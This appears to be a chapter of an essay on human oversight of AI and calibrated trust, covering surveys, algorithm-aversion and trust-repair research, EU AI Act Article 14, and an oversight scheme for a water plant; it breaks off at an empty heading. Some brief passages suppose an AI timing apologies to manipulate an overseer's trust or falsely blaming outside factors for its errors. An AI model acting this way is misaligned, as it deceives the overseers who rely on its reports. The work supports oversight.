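Some people avoid AI altogether. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 51 per cent said they never used chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, report the reasons these people gave:

| Reason for not using chatbots | A major reason | A major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 79% |
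| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |

About 23 per cent of all US adults (45 per cent of the 51 per cent who don't use chatbots) gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them, though many of them probably had other reasons too. Two thirds of the non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. If they stay away, they won't find out whether chatbots have become more accurate.

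Avoiding AI could make people worse at judging it. The quiz teams got much better at choosing between two AIs' answers with practice, and people who never use AI don't get that practice. They may also hold on to outdated beliefs, like the curl users who had not noticed that AI-written bug reports had improved.

On the other hand, people who avoid an AI don't pick up its mistakes. In one of the experiments with tissue samples, people who had used a biased AI without a warning kept repeating its errors after the researchers switched it off. An overseer who does some of the work without AI may find it easier to notice when the AI goes wrong. A radiologist who refuses to use a chatbot at home can still supervise a scan-reading tool, since that job depends mostly on knowing how to read scans.

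People who refuse to take part could also lose the position and authority to intervene. Suppose a hospital asks ten nurses to decide how to use a new AI tool, and the four most sceptical decline. The group then lacks the people most likely to spot problems, and colleagues may not listen to the four if they object later. The remaining six would be more trusting on average than the original ten, although nobody's opinion of AI had changed. This is a conjecture, and the survey of non-users can't test it, because most of them were never going to oversee an AI. A sceptic may also have more influence from outside, for instance as a regulator or a journalist.

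### Deciding that nothing can be done

People who think all AI is manipulative may conclude there is no point in watching it. The closest research concerns online privacy. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, 2019) describes people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. It calls this digital resignation and argues that companies encourage it, for example with privacy policies too long and vague to be useful.

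This kind of resignation seems common. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) describes an earlier survey in which 58 per cent of Americans said both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little. They kept using the internet and handing over their data because refusing seemed futile.

People can also stop following a subject that makes them feel helpless. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 40 per cent of people across 48 markets said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 per cent in 2017. Some said they could do nothing with the information. If constant warnings about AI have a similar effect, they could reduce oversight by ordinary users.

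None of this research shows that suspicion of AI leads to resignation. People avoid the news for many reasons, including its effect on their mood. The people in the privacy research lacked control as well as trust, so their resignation may have been a fairly accurate judgement of their situation. An operator who can shut down a system has more control. She is more likely to give up because her managers ignore her objections than because she suspects the AI, and in that case reassuring her about the AI would not help.

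A belief that the AI can fake any evidence and win any argument is more worrying, because it could make her feel helpless even when she has real control. She might then see no point in testing the water, even though she can do that without the AI.

### More concern and more use

Surveys show that the US public has become more worried about AI while using it more, which suggests that distrust is not driving people away from it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023. That share has hardly changed since, but it has kept rising among adults under 30.

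Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a less steady trend. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Only 27 per cent had some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, and among adults under 30 the share fell from 30 to 20 per cent in one year.

Meanwhile, the share of adults who use chatbots grew from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, although Pew changed the wording of the question in between. About a quarter of adults now use them daily. The youngest adults, whose concern has risen the most, are also the most likely to use chatbots:

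| Age | More concerned than excited, 2021 | More concerned than excited, 2026 | Use chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 55% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 51% | 61% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 47% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 59% | 23% |

The youngest and oldest groups are about equally concerned, but the youngest are nearly three times as likely to use chatbots. Concern evidently doesn't stop most young adults from using AI. It may still put some people off. Comparing age groups can't show whether a worried 25-year-old uses chatbots less than a relaxed one.

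This pattern counts against widespread refusal, but it is compatible with resignation, because resigned people keep using what they distrust. It is equally compatible with sensible use, such as drafting letters with a chatbot and checking the facts. To tell resignation from sensible use, we would need to know whether people check what AI tells them and whether they still think AI can be controlled.

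### Demands for oversight

Most Americans have not given up on political control of AI. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate it, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. Nearly eight in ten had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, so most people don't seem to be avoiding the subject.

Americans also strongly support particular kinds of oversight. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 per cent of adults wanted AI companies to disclose the results of safety tests, and the same share wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Four in five would let the federal government block a system that posed a risk. In an earlier survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup found majorities in favour of government regulation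 and testing by independent experts.

However, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If 65 per cent think the government has done too little and 67 per cent doubt its ability, at least 32 per cent must hold both views (65 + 67 − 100). The figures come from different surveys, so this is only an estimate, but it suggests that about a third of adults or more want control over AI and doubt that the government can provide it. This is close to how Draper and Turow describe digital resignation.

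People who had given up on oversight would have little reason to ask for more regulation, yet some of the strongest demand for it comes from the group with the least confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 74 per cent lacked that confidence and 77 per cent thought the government had done too little, compared with 61 and 53 per cent of Republicans. Party loyalty probably explains part of the difference between the parties. The share of Democrats who lacked confidence rose by 20 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, a period in which a Republican replaced a Democrat as president.

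Distrust of AI companies may be one source of the demand for oversight. Democrats are less likely than Republicans to trust companies to develop AI responsibly, and more likely to want regulation. But this is only a correlation, and Democrats tend to favour regulation of business in general, so we can't conclude that making people more suspicious of AI would make them demand more oversight.

Support for a ban also seems to depend on the alternative, which it would not if voters were suspicious of all AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a poll in which 57 per cent of voters supported banning a local data centre if the alternative was to build it without any AI-specific rules. Support fell to 38 per cent when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and the poll's wording may have influenced the result. Even so, many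 voters wary of AI were willing to accept it with safeguards.

Supporting oversight in a survey takes much less effort than overseeing AI. Someone who wants independent experts to test AI is asking others to oversee it for her, which is reasonable because she probably couldn't inspect a frontier model herself. But we can't infer from her support for testing whether she would report a chatbot's dangerous advice.

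## How trust is lost after errors and how it is repaired

An overseer who watches an AI long enough will see it make a mistake. If she then stops listening to it, she may reject its next correct warning, even if the system is still more accurate than she is. Researchers have measured how quickly trust falls after an error and tested several ways to restore it. Some give people evidence that the system works well, while others make people feel better about it whether or not it does.

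### Why trust falls faster than it grows

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people which of two pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, participants chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid. Trust fell more after the aid's failures than it rose after its successes. It fell further after a failure if the participant's final answer was wrong, and rose further after a success if the participant's first answer had been wrong.

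Yang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Their trust in a pump rose slowly while it worked and dropped sharply both times it failed.

This asymmetry is partly rational. Suppose an operator thinks her AI is equally likely to be a good system that is right 95 per cent of the time or a mediocre one that is right 70 per cent. Both usually succeed, so a success multiplies the odds that she has the good system by only about 1.4 (0.95/0.70). A failure is six times as common with the mediocre system, so it divides those odds by six. One failure therefore cuts the probability that she has the good system from 50 to 14 per cent, and it takes six successes to restore it.

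She should still come to trust a good system in the long run, because it succeeds 19 times for every failure. After 19 successes and one failure, in any order, the odds are about 55 to 1 that she has the good system. So the asymmetry alone doesn't explain why someone would permanently give up on a reliable AI. She would have to overreact to its failures or stop noticing its successes.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found that trust can be slow to recover. Participants saw an AI's answers to 60 questions, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but had high confidence scores. That group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for people who saw no such errors, and its bets stayed lower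 even though the scores were reliable for the remaining 45 questions. Its members also judged only 78 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 89 per cent for the other group.

The questions had fictional premises, so participants could judge the answers only by the confidence score, and five confident errors in a row gave them good reason to doubt it. Trust was slow to recover after those five errors, but a single planted confident error had no significant effect.

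### Giving up on a more accurate algorithm

The best-known evidence of overreaction comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), named for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In five experiments, participants predicted either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, which were usually their own but in one experiment were someone else's.

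In four of the experiments, the researchers varied whose practice forecasts people saw compared with the right answers before they chose: the model's, the human's, both or neither. The model was always more accurate. Human errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasts about students and nearly twice as large in forecasts about airline passengers.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had also seen the human's forecasts, most of whom had seen the model forecast more accurately. Among those who saw the model do better, the difference was significant in three of the four experiments. In the first experiment, seeing the model's errors lowered average confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 out of 5. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in their own forecasts.

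These people did not start out suspicious. In one of the airline experiments, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Those who had seen its forecasts still expected about 15. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) also suggests that people rely less on algorithms after an error partly because they expected too much of them and partly because they doubt that algorithms can learn from their mistakes. If so, overselling an AI could cause overtrust at first and disuse later.

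In that airline experiment, most people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast still chose it after seeing its forecasts. The share was 55 per cent, compared with 63 per cent among those who had not seen them.

Later work suggests that the kind of error matters. In four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make blatant mistakes, which even someone with little expertise would recognise. People could therefore rely too little on an AI that makes fewer mistakes than a person if its mistakes are more blatant.

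People may not be put off merely because an answer comes from an algorithm. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to economic questions and found no sign that they favoured those from humans.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

After a mistake, a machine can apologise, deny responsibility, explain what happened or promise to do better. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested an apology from a robot that helped with construction tasks. Average trust was 65.3 before people had worked with the robot, rose to 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully and fell to 57.0 after it failed. The robot then displayed a sad face and apologised, without giving any evidence that it would do better next time. Trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. In a second task,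 an apology recovered 38 per cent.

The evidence is mixed on which statements best repair trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments with robots, reports that an apology that accepts blame can restore more trust than a denial, and that a denial can be worse than no attempt at repair. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study in which the most effective explanation blamed outside factors. A faulty machine could give that explanation even if it were false.

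Verbal repairs seem to lose their effect when failures continue. *When Robots Say No* reports that Esterwood and Robert tested all four strategies on a robot that kept making mistakes, and none restored trust to its original level. According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repairs. This loss of trust offers some protection against a system that fails often, but less against one that fails rarely and disastrously.

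Research on language models has mostly examined apologies themselves rather than their effect on reliance. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. They generally preferred the explanatory ones, but disagreed about what was appropriate after a chatbot had made something up. The study did not test whether an apology made people better at judging the chatbot's next answer.

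A language model's apology may also be a poor guide to what it will do next. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had language models play a game in which they could cooperate with each other or defect, then apologise and pay compensation. One model, Mistral, expressed regret in exactly the same words in two exchanges, but paid nothing in one and 3 units in the other. After apologising or paying, the models sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected again. The paper recommends judging repair by an agent's later behaviour.

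### Reassurance and evidence

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples of what a robot might say after a failed delivery. In one, it apologises and promises not to repeat the mistake. In another, it explains that a smudge on its cameras confused it and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. People may find both messages reassuring, but they can check the second by looking at the lens.

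Suppose the AI at the water plant has raised a false alarm, and the operator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its developers have fixed the cause. A fixed AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and an unfixed one 70 per cent. If the AI would apologise either way, its apology gives her no information, so she should stay at 50 per cent. But if she tests it on ten past incidents whose answers it hasn't seen, and it gets them all right, the probability that it is fixed rises to just over 95 per cent, because an unfixed AI would pass that test only about 3 per cent of the time.

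If the apology makes her trust the AI more anyway, she will reject its output less often without being any better at telling good output from bad. This could help by accident if she had overreacted to the false alarm. But the apology would raise her trust just as much if the AI were still broken, and she would then rely on it too much. A manipulative AI could follow each error with a well-timed apology. The test is safer because a broken system will probably fail it.

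Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explanations may make people more willing to accept a system but often don't make decisions more accurate. Putting more effort into verification did make people less complacent about wrong recommendations.

### Letting people adjust the output

People are much more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and their own. Some had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose them, while others could adjust each one by a limited amount. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task and 280 people. The table shows how many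 people chose the model:

| What people predicted | Fixed forecasts | Adjustable forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores (laboratory, 2018) | 32% | 76% |
| States' airline passengers (online, 2018) | 47% | 75% |
| Students' test scores (online, 2018) | 47% | 70% |
| Bicycle rentals (online, 2025) | 51% | 74% |

The size of the permitted change hardly affected how many people chose the model. In the online experiment with test scores, 71 per cent chose it when they could adjust its forecasts by 10 percentiles, and 68 per cent chose it when they could adjust them by only 2.

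Transparency had much less effect. Bohlen and colleagues showed some people charts of how the weather and the time of day affected the model's forecasts. About 64 per cent of them chose the model, compared with 60 per cent of people who had not seen the charts, and the difference was not significant.

In these experiments, people who could adjust the forecasts generally did better, because they relied more on a model that was more accurate than they were. But their adjustments did not usually improve on the model. People who could change the bicycle forecasts as much as they liked were off by 100 bicycles on average, compared with about 80 for the model.

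A final experiment in the 2018 paper shows a risk of this method. For ten forecasts, some people had to use the model's figures unchanged and others could adjust them. After learning how large the errors had been, only those who could not adjust the figures became significantly less satisfied and less confident. Dietvorst and colleagues write that control made satisfaction "more impervious to performance feedback". This helps if the model is good, but it could also keep people using a bad one, because control over the output reduces algorithm aversion without giving people any evidence that the algorithm is accurate.

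It is also harder to apply to warnings than to forecasts. The water plant could let its operator choose how much sensor drift triggers a warning, but she might set the threshold so high that a dangerous fault would not trigger one.

### Showing a track record

People don't always draw the right conclusion from an AI's track record. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people generally trusted an AI more, and performed better, as they learned how its predictions had turned out. But after trusting the AI on a question where they would have done better alone, they trusted it less on the next question, and this drop in trust was associated with worse performance.

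The people who avoided the more accurate model in the 2015 experiments had also seen its track record. They may have avoided it partly because its advantage was hard to notice. In the first experiment, the model's practice forecasts for 15 students were off by 23 percentiles on average, and the participants' own by 27. The aversion seems to have been weaker in the airline experiments, where the model's errors were about half as large as people's. By contrast, the students who discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser soon learned to side with it when it was always right.

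Building a record takes time when warnings are rare. If the AI at the water plant issues one warning a month, the six successes needed to make up for a failure take half a year, and they count only if the operator checks each warning. Testing the AI on past incidents is faster. But a good record on sensor faults is weak evidence of how the AI would behave if its goal were to control the pumps.

### Declining to answer when unsure

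An AI could also avoid some errors by giving no advice when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call AI abstention. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to this. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions and could change each answer after seeing an AI's response. One group read that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and it gave them no advice on two of the first six decisions. The other group received advice on all six. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

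Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, those who had experienced abstention accepted the final advice 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 38.2 per cent for those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, those who had experienced abstention accepted it slightly less often (68.1 compared with 73.4 per cent), but the difference was not significant.

All the advice was sound, so the study did not test how trust is repaired after an error. The researchers also chose at random when the AI would abstain, so people could learn nothing about its reliability from its abstentions. Abstention led the self-rated experts to rely on the AI more, but it did not significantly raise their confidence in its recommendations, so it is unclear whether they trusted it more.

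Abstention may have increased acceptance partly by reducing effort. The self-rated experts reported about 20 per cent less mental burden with abstention, though Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that this accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase. Without abstention, these people became less willing to take advice over time. When their first answer was poor, they accepted the AI's advice 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. People may therefore start to ignore an AI because they are tired of weighing its advice, even if it has never been wrong, and in that case an apology or a better record would not help.

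An AI that abstained for good reasons would give people a break from its advice and evidence that the advice had become more reliable. If the AI that is right 90 per cent of the time withheld its doubtful answers instead of flagging them, about 95 per cent of the answers it still gave would be right, and people who checked them would see the improvement.

But too much caution also reduced earnings in another part of the betting experiment. After the AI gave five right answers with low confidence scores, participants earned about 4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for those who saw only reliable scores and 4.0 cents for those who saw five confident errors.

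Abstention is riskier when the AI's job is to give warnings. An operator usually takes silence to mean that all is well, so an AI that can't tell whether a sensor is faulty should report its uncertainty instead of staying silent.

### Suspicion that did not come from experience

Most of these methods assume that a person trusted the system until it failed. An apology makes little sense to someone who distrusted the AI before it had done anything. *Algorithm Aversion* can't show how to gain such people's trust either, because its participants generally began with more confidence in the model than in themselves.

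The adjustable forecasts are more relevant. In most of those experiments, people chose between the model's forecasts and their own before they had seen the model at work. Many of those offered fixed forecasts turned them down, but far fewer of those offered adjustable ones did. A little control can therefore overcome reluctance that doesn't come from experience. But the people who refused fixed forecasts may have wanted control, or thought they could do better, without suspecting the model of anything. Being able to change a forecast by 2 percentiles gives no real protection to someone who fears manipulation, so it shouldn't reassure her.

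Describing an algorithm as normal may also help. People tend to judge a mistake more harshly when an algorithm makes it than when a person does. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested whether presenting algorithms as the conventional way to make the decision would reduce this bias. But a bad algorithm can be conventional too, so this is another form of reassurance.

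A track record should work well on a sceptic who is open to evidence. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that an AI's warnings are right 10 per cent of the time or 50 per cent. A correct warning is five times as likely from the better system, so it should multiply her odds that she has the better system by five. A false warning should cut those odds by a little less than half. Because she expects so few correct warnings, one should outweigh two false ones, whereas errors usually affect trust more than successes do. If she has blanket suspicion, she will give the correct warning no weight, and if she fears manipulation, she may see it as an attempt to win her trust.

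She might still act on a warning that she can check by hand, even if she remains just as suspicious of the AI afterwards.

None of these experiments specifically recruited people who distrusted all AI from the start, so we don't know whether any of the methods would change their minds. Researchers could recruit such people and give half of them warnings they can test for themselves. They could then send everyone a mixture of true and false warnings, to see whether those who had done the tests responded to more of only the true warnings or more of both kinds.

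## What calibrated trust requires of operators, institutions and the public

To calibrate her trust in an AI, an operator needs information about how often it is right, time to check its output and the authority to overrule it. European Union law will require the companies that build or use high-risk systems to provide some of this.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act makes providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, responsible for designing them so that people can oversee them effectively. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote its list of what overseers must be able to do, so far as the circumstances call for it:

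- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop

A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

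The Act counts safety components in the water supply as high-risk, so these duties will probably cover the AI at the water plant, but they don't apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. One reason was a delay in preparing the technical standards that would help companies comply.

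Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private water company that installed its AI in 2026 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 as long as it kept much the same system.

### A law that mentions only over-reliance

Article 14 warns overseers about relying on AI too much but doesn't mention relying on it too little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions and that, as far as they know, no earlier EU law mentioned a cognitive bias. The legislative history does little to explain the choice.

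One concern is that efforts to prevent automation bias could teach overseers to discount AI output systematically. A provider that wants to prove its compliance has a reason to design its system to encourage this. For example, it might make users confirm twice before accepting a recommendation but let them reject one with a single click. Wrong rejections would then harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions.

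Laux and Ruschemeier also offer a defence of the Act. Legislators may have decided to tolerate some human error as long as humans keep power over decisions. Oversight exists to reduce the risks that AI creates, and an overseer who corrects too much may serve that purpose better than one who corrects too little.

This defence works better for an AI that makes decisions about people than for one that issues warnings. If a recruiter wrongly overrules an AI's ranking of job applicants, a human has at least made the choice. But when the operator at the water plant dismisses a correct warning, the residents drink under-treated water, and having a human make the decision does little to make up for that. Because the harm doesn't come from the AI, a law about the risks of AI can easily fail to cover it.

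The gap is smaller than it looks, because overseers must understand a system's capacities as well as its limitations. An operator who dismisses a reliable warning as "only the AI" has not understood the system's capacities. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, records that the European Parliament wanted to go further and tell overseers not to interfere when interfering would increase risks or harm performance. The version of the legislation that Sterz and colleagues quote does not include this clause.

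Technical standards could close the gap without a change in the law. Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on automation bias and other relevant biases, which would include the tendency to reject good advice from algorithms. They also explain that courts would struggle to prove automation bias from a single decision, since anyone can accept one wrong answer. A single dismissed warning is similarly weak evidence of excessive distrust, so finding out which way an overseer errs requires records of many decisions.

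### Distrust built into institutions

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by organising distrust. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all assume that officials may fail or abuse their position, and because these checks exist, citizens can trust officials without watching each one. Laux applies this idea to the people who oversee AI. He assumes that some will lack competence and others will have bad incentives, and proposes six principles for limiting the damage:

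- **Justification:** an institution shows, preferably with test results, that its overseers can do the job.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the companies they audit.
- **Collective decisions:** several people share important judgements.
- **Limited competence:** no single institution controls all the oversight.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can challenge decisions and hold overseers responsible.
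- **Transparency:** the public can see how oversight works and how well overseers perform.

The distrust here is aimed at the overseers rather than at everything the AI produces. It can still do much of the work that people expect from suspicion of AI. The table compares the suspicious and neutral overseers from the earlier example with two or three neutral overseers who review every output independently:

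| Who reviews each output | Faults caught (of 100) | Sound outputs rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| One suspicious overseer | 96 | 539 |
| One neutral overseer | 77 | 204 |
| Two neutral overseers, either can reject | 95 | 362 |
| Two neutral overseers, both must agree to reject | 60 | 46 |
| Three neutral overseers, the majority decides | 87 | 118 |

Two neutral overseers who can each reject an output catch almost as many faults as the suspicious one, and they reject 177 fewer sound outputs. Three overseers deciding by majority vote make fewer errors of both kinds than a single neutral overseer. This supports Laux's criticism of another part of Article 14, which requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. He thinks two people are almost always too few to benefit from pooling their judgements, and would add a third.

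Three reviewers cost three times as much as one, so this arrangement makes sense only for important decisions. The benefit also shrinks if the reviewers make the same mistakes, for example because they trained together or can see each other's verdicts. The principles can conflict too. Laux notes that rotating auditors protects their independence but makes it harder for them to gain experience.

Institutions can also be biased towards suspicion. If reviewers examine only the outputs that an overseer accepted, she will soon learn that rejecting an output never gets her into trouble.

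### False assumptions about human oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends Laux's principles. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also describes several false assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much from a human overseer.

One requirement of calibrated trust is that overseers have the authority to intervene. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could officially change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

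Calibrated trust also requires overseers to share the aims of oversight. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system compared welfare recipients' income records and issued debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many approved notices without checking them properly.

More suspicion of the algorithm would have helped little in either case. A Polish adviser who distrusted every result would still have been unable to change any of them. An organisation that wants better oversight may therefore achieve more by changing its targets and giving staff real authority than by warning them about AI.

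The EDPS recommends regular outside audits that check, among other things, how uncritically operators follow a system. Its example is VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk. Police officers followed its assessments 95 per cent of the time. The EDPS acknowledges that this could reflect trust in the tool, and the figure alone doesn't show whether officers accepted the wrong assessments along with the right ones. The proposed audits would check for blind acceptance but not blind rejection, so they could miss a police force that ignored half of a good system's assessments.

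### A scheme for the water plant

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to find out whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI. This takes little effort, but a company could satisfy that item with a single slide. Researchers can instead test whether overseers find errors and override the right outputs, which gives better evidence but takes time and expertise.

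The water plant could run a modest version of the second approach. Its managers would start by recording the AI's errors separately for each type of fault. Suppose the record for one year looks like this:

| Type of fault | Warnings | Correct warnings | Faults without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | 60 | 42 | 3 |
| Worn pump | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Leak | 40 | 4 | 12 |

Overall, 33 per cent of the warnings were correct. An operator who knew only this figure would trust sensor warnings too little, since 70 per cent of them were right, and leak warnings too much, since only 10 per cent were. The last column shows how far she can rely on the absence of a warning. The AI missed only 3 of 45 sensor faults but 12 of 16 leaks, so the plant still needs regular inspections for leaks.

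The managers would then grade the warnings by both the chance of a fault and the harm it could do. A 5 per cent chance of unsafe drinking water deserves a more urgent signal than a 90 per cent chance of a worn pump. The display should show the chance separately, or the operator may read "red" as "certain" and trust red warnings less after a false alarm. Red warnings should also be rare, as the clinics in Nairobi found.

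Each warning would come with evidence that the operator can check without the AI's help. When the chlorine sensor reads too high, for example, the pump's log should show a smaller dose than usual for the same amount and quality of water. The warning could include that log, the date of the sensor's last calibration and instructions for the hand test. A fluent explanation is a poor substitute for such evidence. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians were less accurate when given wrong treatment recommendations with simple explanations.

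### Scoring both kinds of mistake

The managers need test cases with known answers to learn how well the operator uses these warnings. Airports use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted them. But if every test is a planted threat, a screener who stops every bag gets a perfect score. The plant's tests must therefore include both correct and false warnings, and both correct and false all-clears.

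Suppose the operator works through 80 recorded incidents in a simulator and decides in each whether there is a real fault:

| What the AI reported | Test cases | Operator's mistakes | What she did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warning | 20 | 12 | Dismissed a real fault |
| False warning | 20 | 4 | Believed in a fault that didn't exist |
| Correct all-clear | 20 | 2 | Believed in a fault that didn't exist |
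| False all-clear | 20 | 14 | Missed a real fault |

She wrongly rejected 14 of the AI's 40 correct reports and wrongly accepted 18 of its 40 false ones. These totals are similar, but 26 of her 32 mistakes left a real fault in place. Her main problem is that she assumes the plant is working, whatever the AI reports. Telling her to be more suspicious of AI might help her question false all-clears, but it could also make her dismiss more of the correct warnings.

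A blanket sceptic would instead make most of her mistakes on correct warnings and correct all-clears. She would need to see the AI's record and practise on cases where it was right. An operator who made mistakes on both correct and incorrect output, whether warnings or all-clears, would need help telling good output from bad.

If the operator tests the water after a false warning and finds nothing wrong, her response should count as correct. Otherwise the scores would discourage her from checking. The managers could also send test warnings during real shifts, but because real faults are rare, the tests would soon outnumber them. The managers would have to count ignoring a test as a mistake, or she might learn to treat every warning as a drill.

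Twenty cases of each kind can reveal a serious weakness but are too few to measure it precisely. Someone who dismisses 12 of 20 correct warnings might dismiss from 40 to 80 per cent of them in the long run. The scores are therefore better suited to training than to ranking staff or deciding their pay.

An operator's workplace rules also affect which mistakes she makes. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who has to file a report after each override may let a wrong output through if she expects to struggle to explain the override. If managers punish only missed faults, she has a reason to reject anything doubtful. Asking for a short note whether she accepts or rejects an important output would avoid favouring either mistake.

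### Dividing cases between AI and people

Some professionals might do better if they didn't combine their judgement with an AI's. In a 2025 article in the journal *Radiology*, the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed giving AI and radiologists separate roles. The AI could gather the patient's background before the radiologist reads the scan, or it could help write the report afterwards. Alternatively, the AI could handle some cases alone and radiologists others, with the two working together on the rest.

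Dividing the cases between AI and radiologists would prevent the errors that radiologists made when they combined an AI's predictions with their own readings. Radiologists cannot neglect the AI's advice on scans it handles alone, or rely too much on advice they never see. Agarwal and colleagues' calculations also favoured such a division.

Having an AI pass its uncertain cases to people improves accuracy only if people judge those cases better than the AI would. Suppose an AI is confident about 600 of 1,000 scans and gets 594 of them right. It would get 306 of the other 400 right, for a total of 900. If radiologists read those 400 instead and get 340 right, the total rises to 934. If they get only 280 right, it falls to 874, and the hospital would have done better to leave every scan to the AI. Scans that are hard for an AI may well be hard for people too.

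The AI must also detect which cases it can't handle. The EDPS lists the assumption that it will do so as false, since a system may fail to detect that a situation is unusual. An AI that wasn't trained on scans of a certain rare tumour might classify one as normal with high confidence, and no radiologist would look at it.

The hospital could guard against this by checking a random sample of the confident cases. If it checked 60 of the 600 each month, it would find an average of 0.6 errors a month while the AI was 99 per cent accurate, and 3 a month if accuracy fell to 95 per cent. The hospital might take several months to notice the decline, and by then some patients would have gone without treatment. A cautious hospital could begin by giving the AI only the clearest cases, then add more as the AI's record grows.

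Separating the roles of the human and the AI works better for reading scans than for handling warnings. The AI at the water plant is there to alert the operator to faults she can't see on her screen, and she would lose that benefit if she worked without its messages.

### Trust for people who cannot test the system

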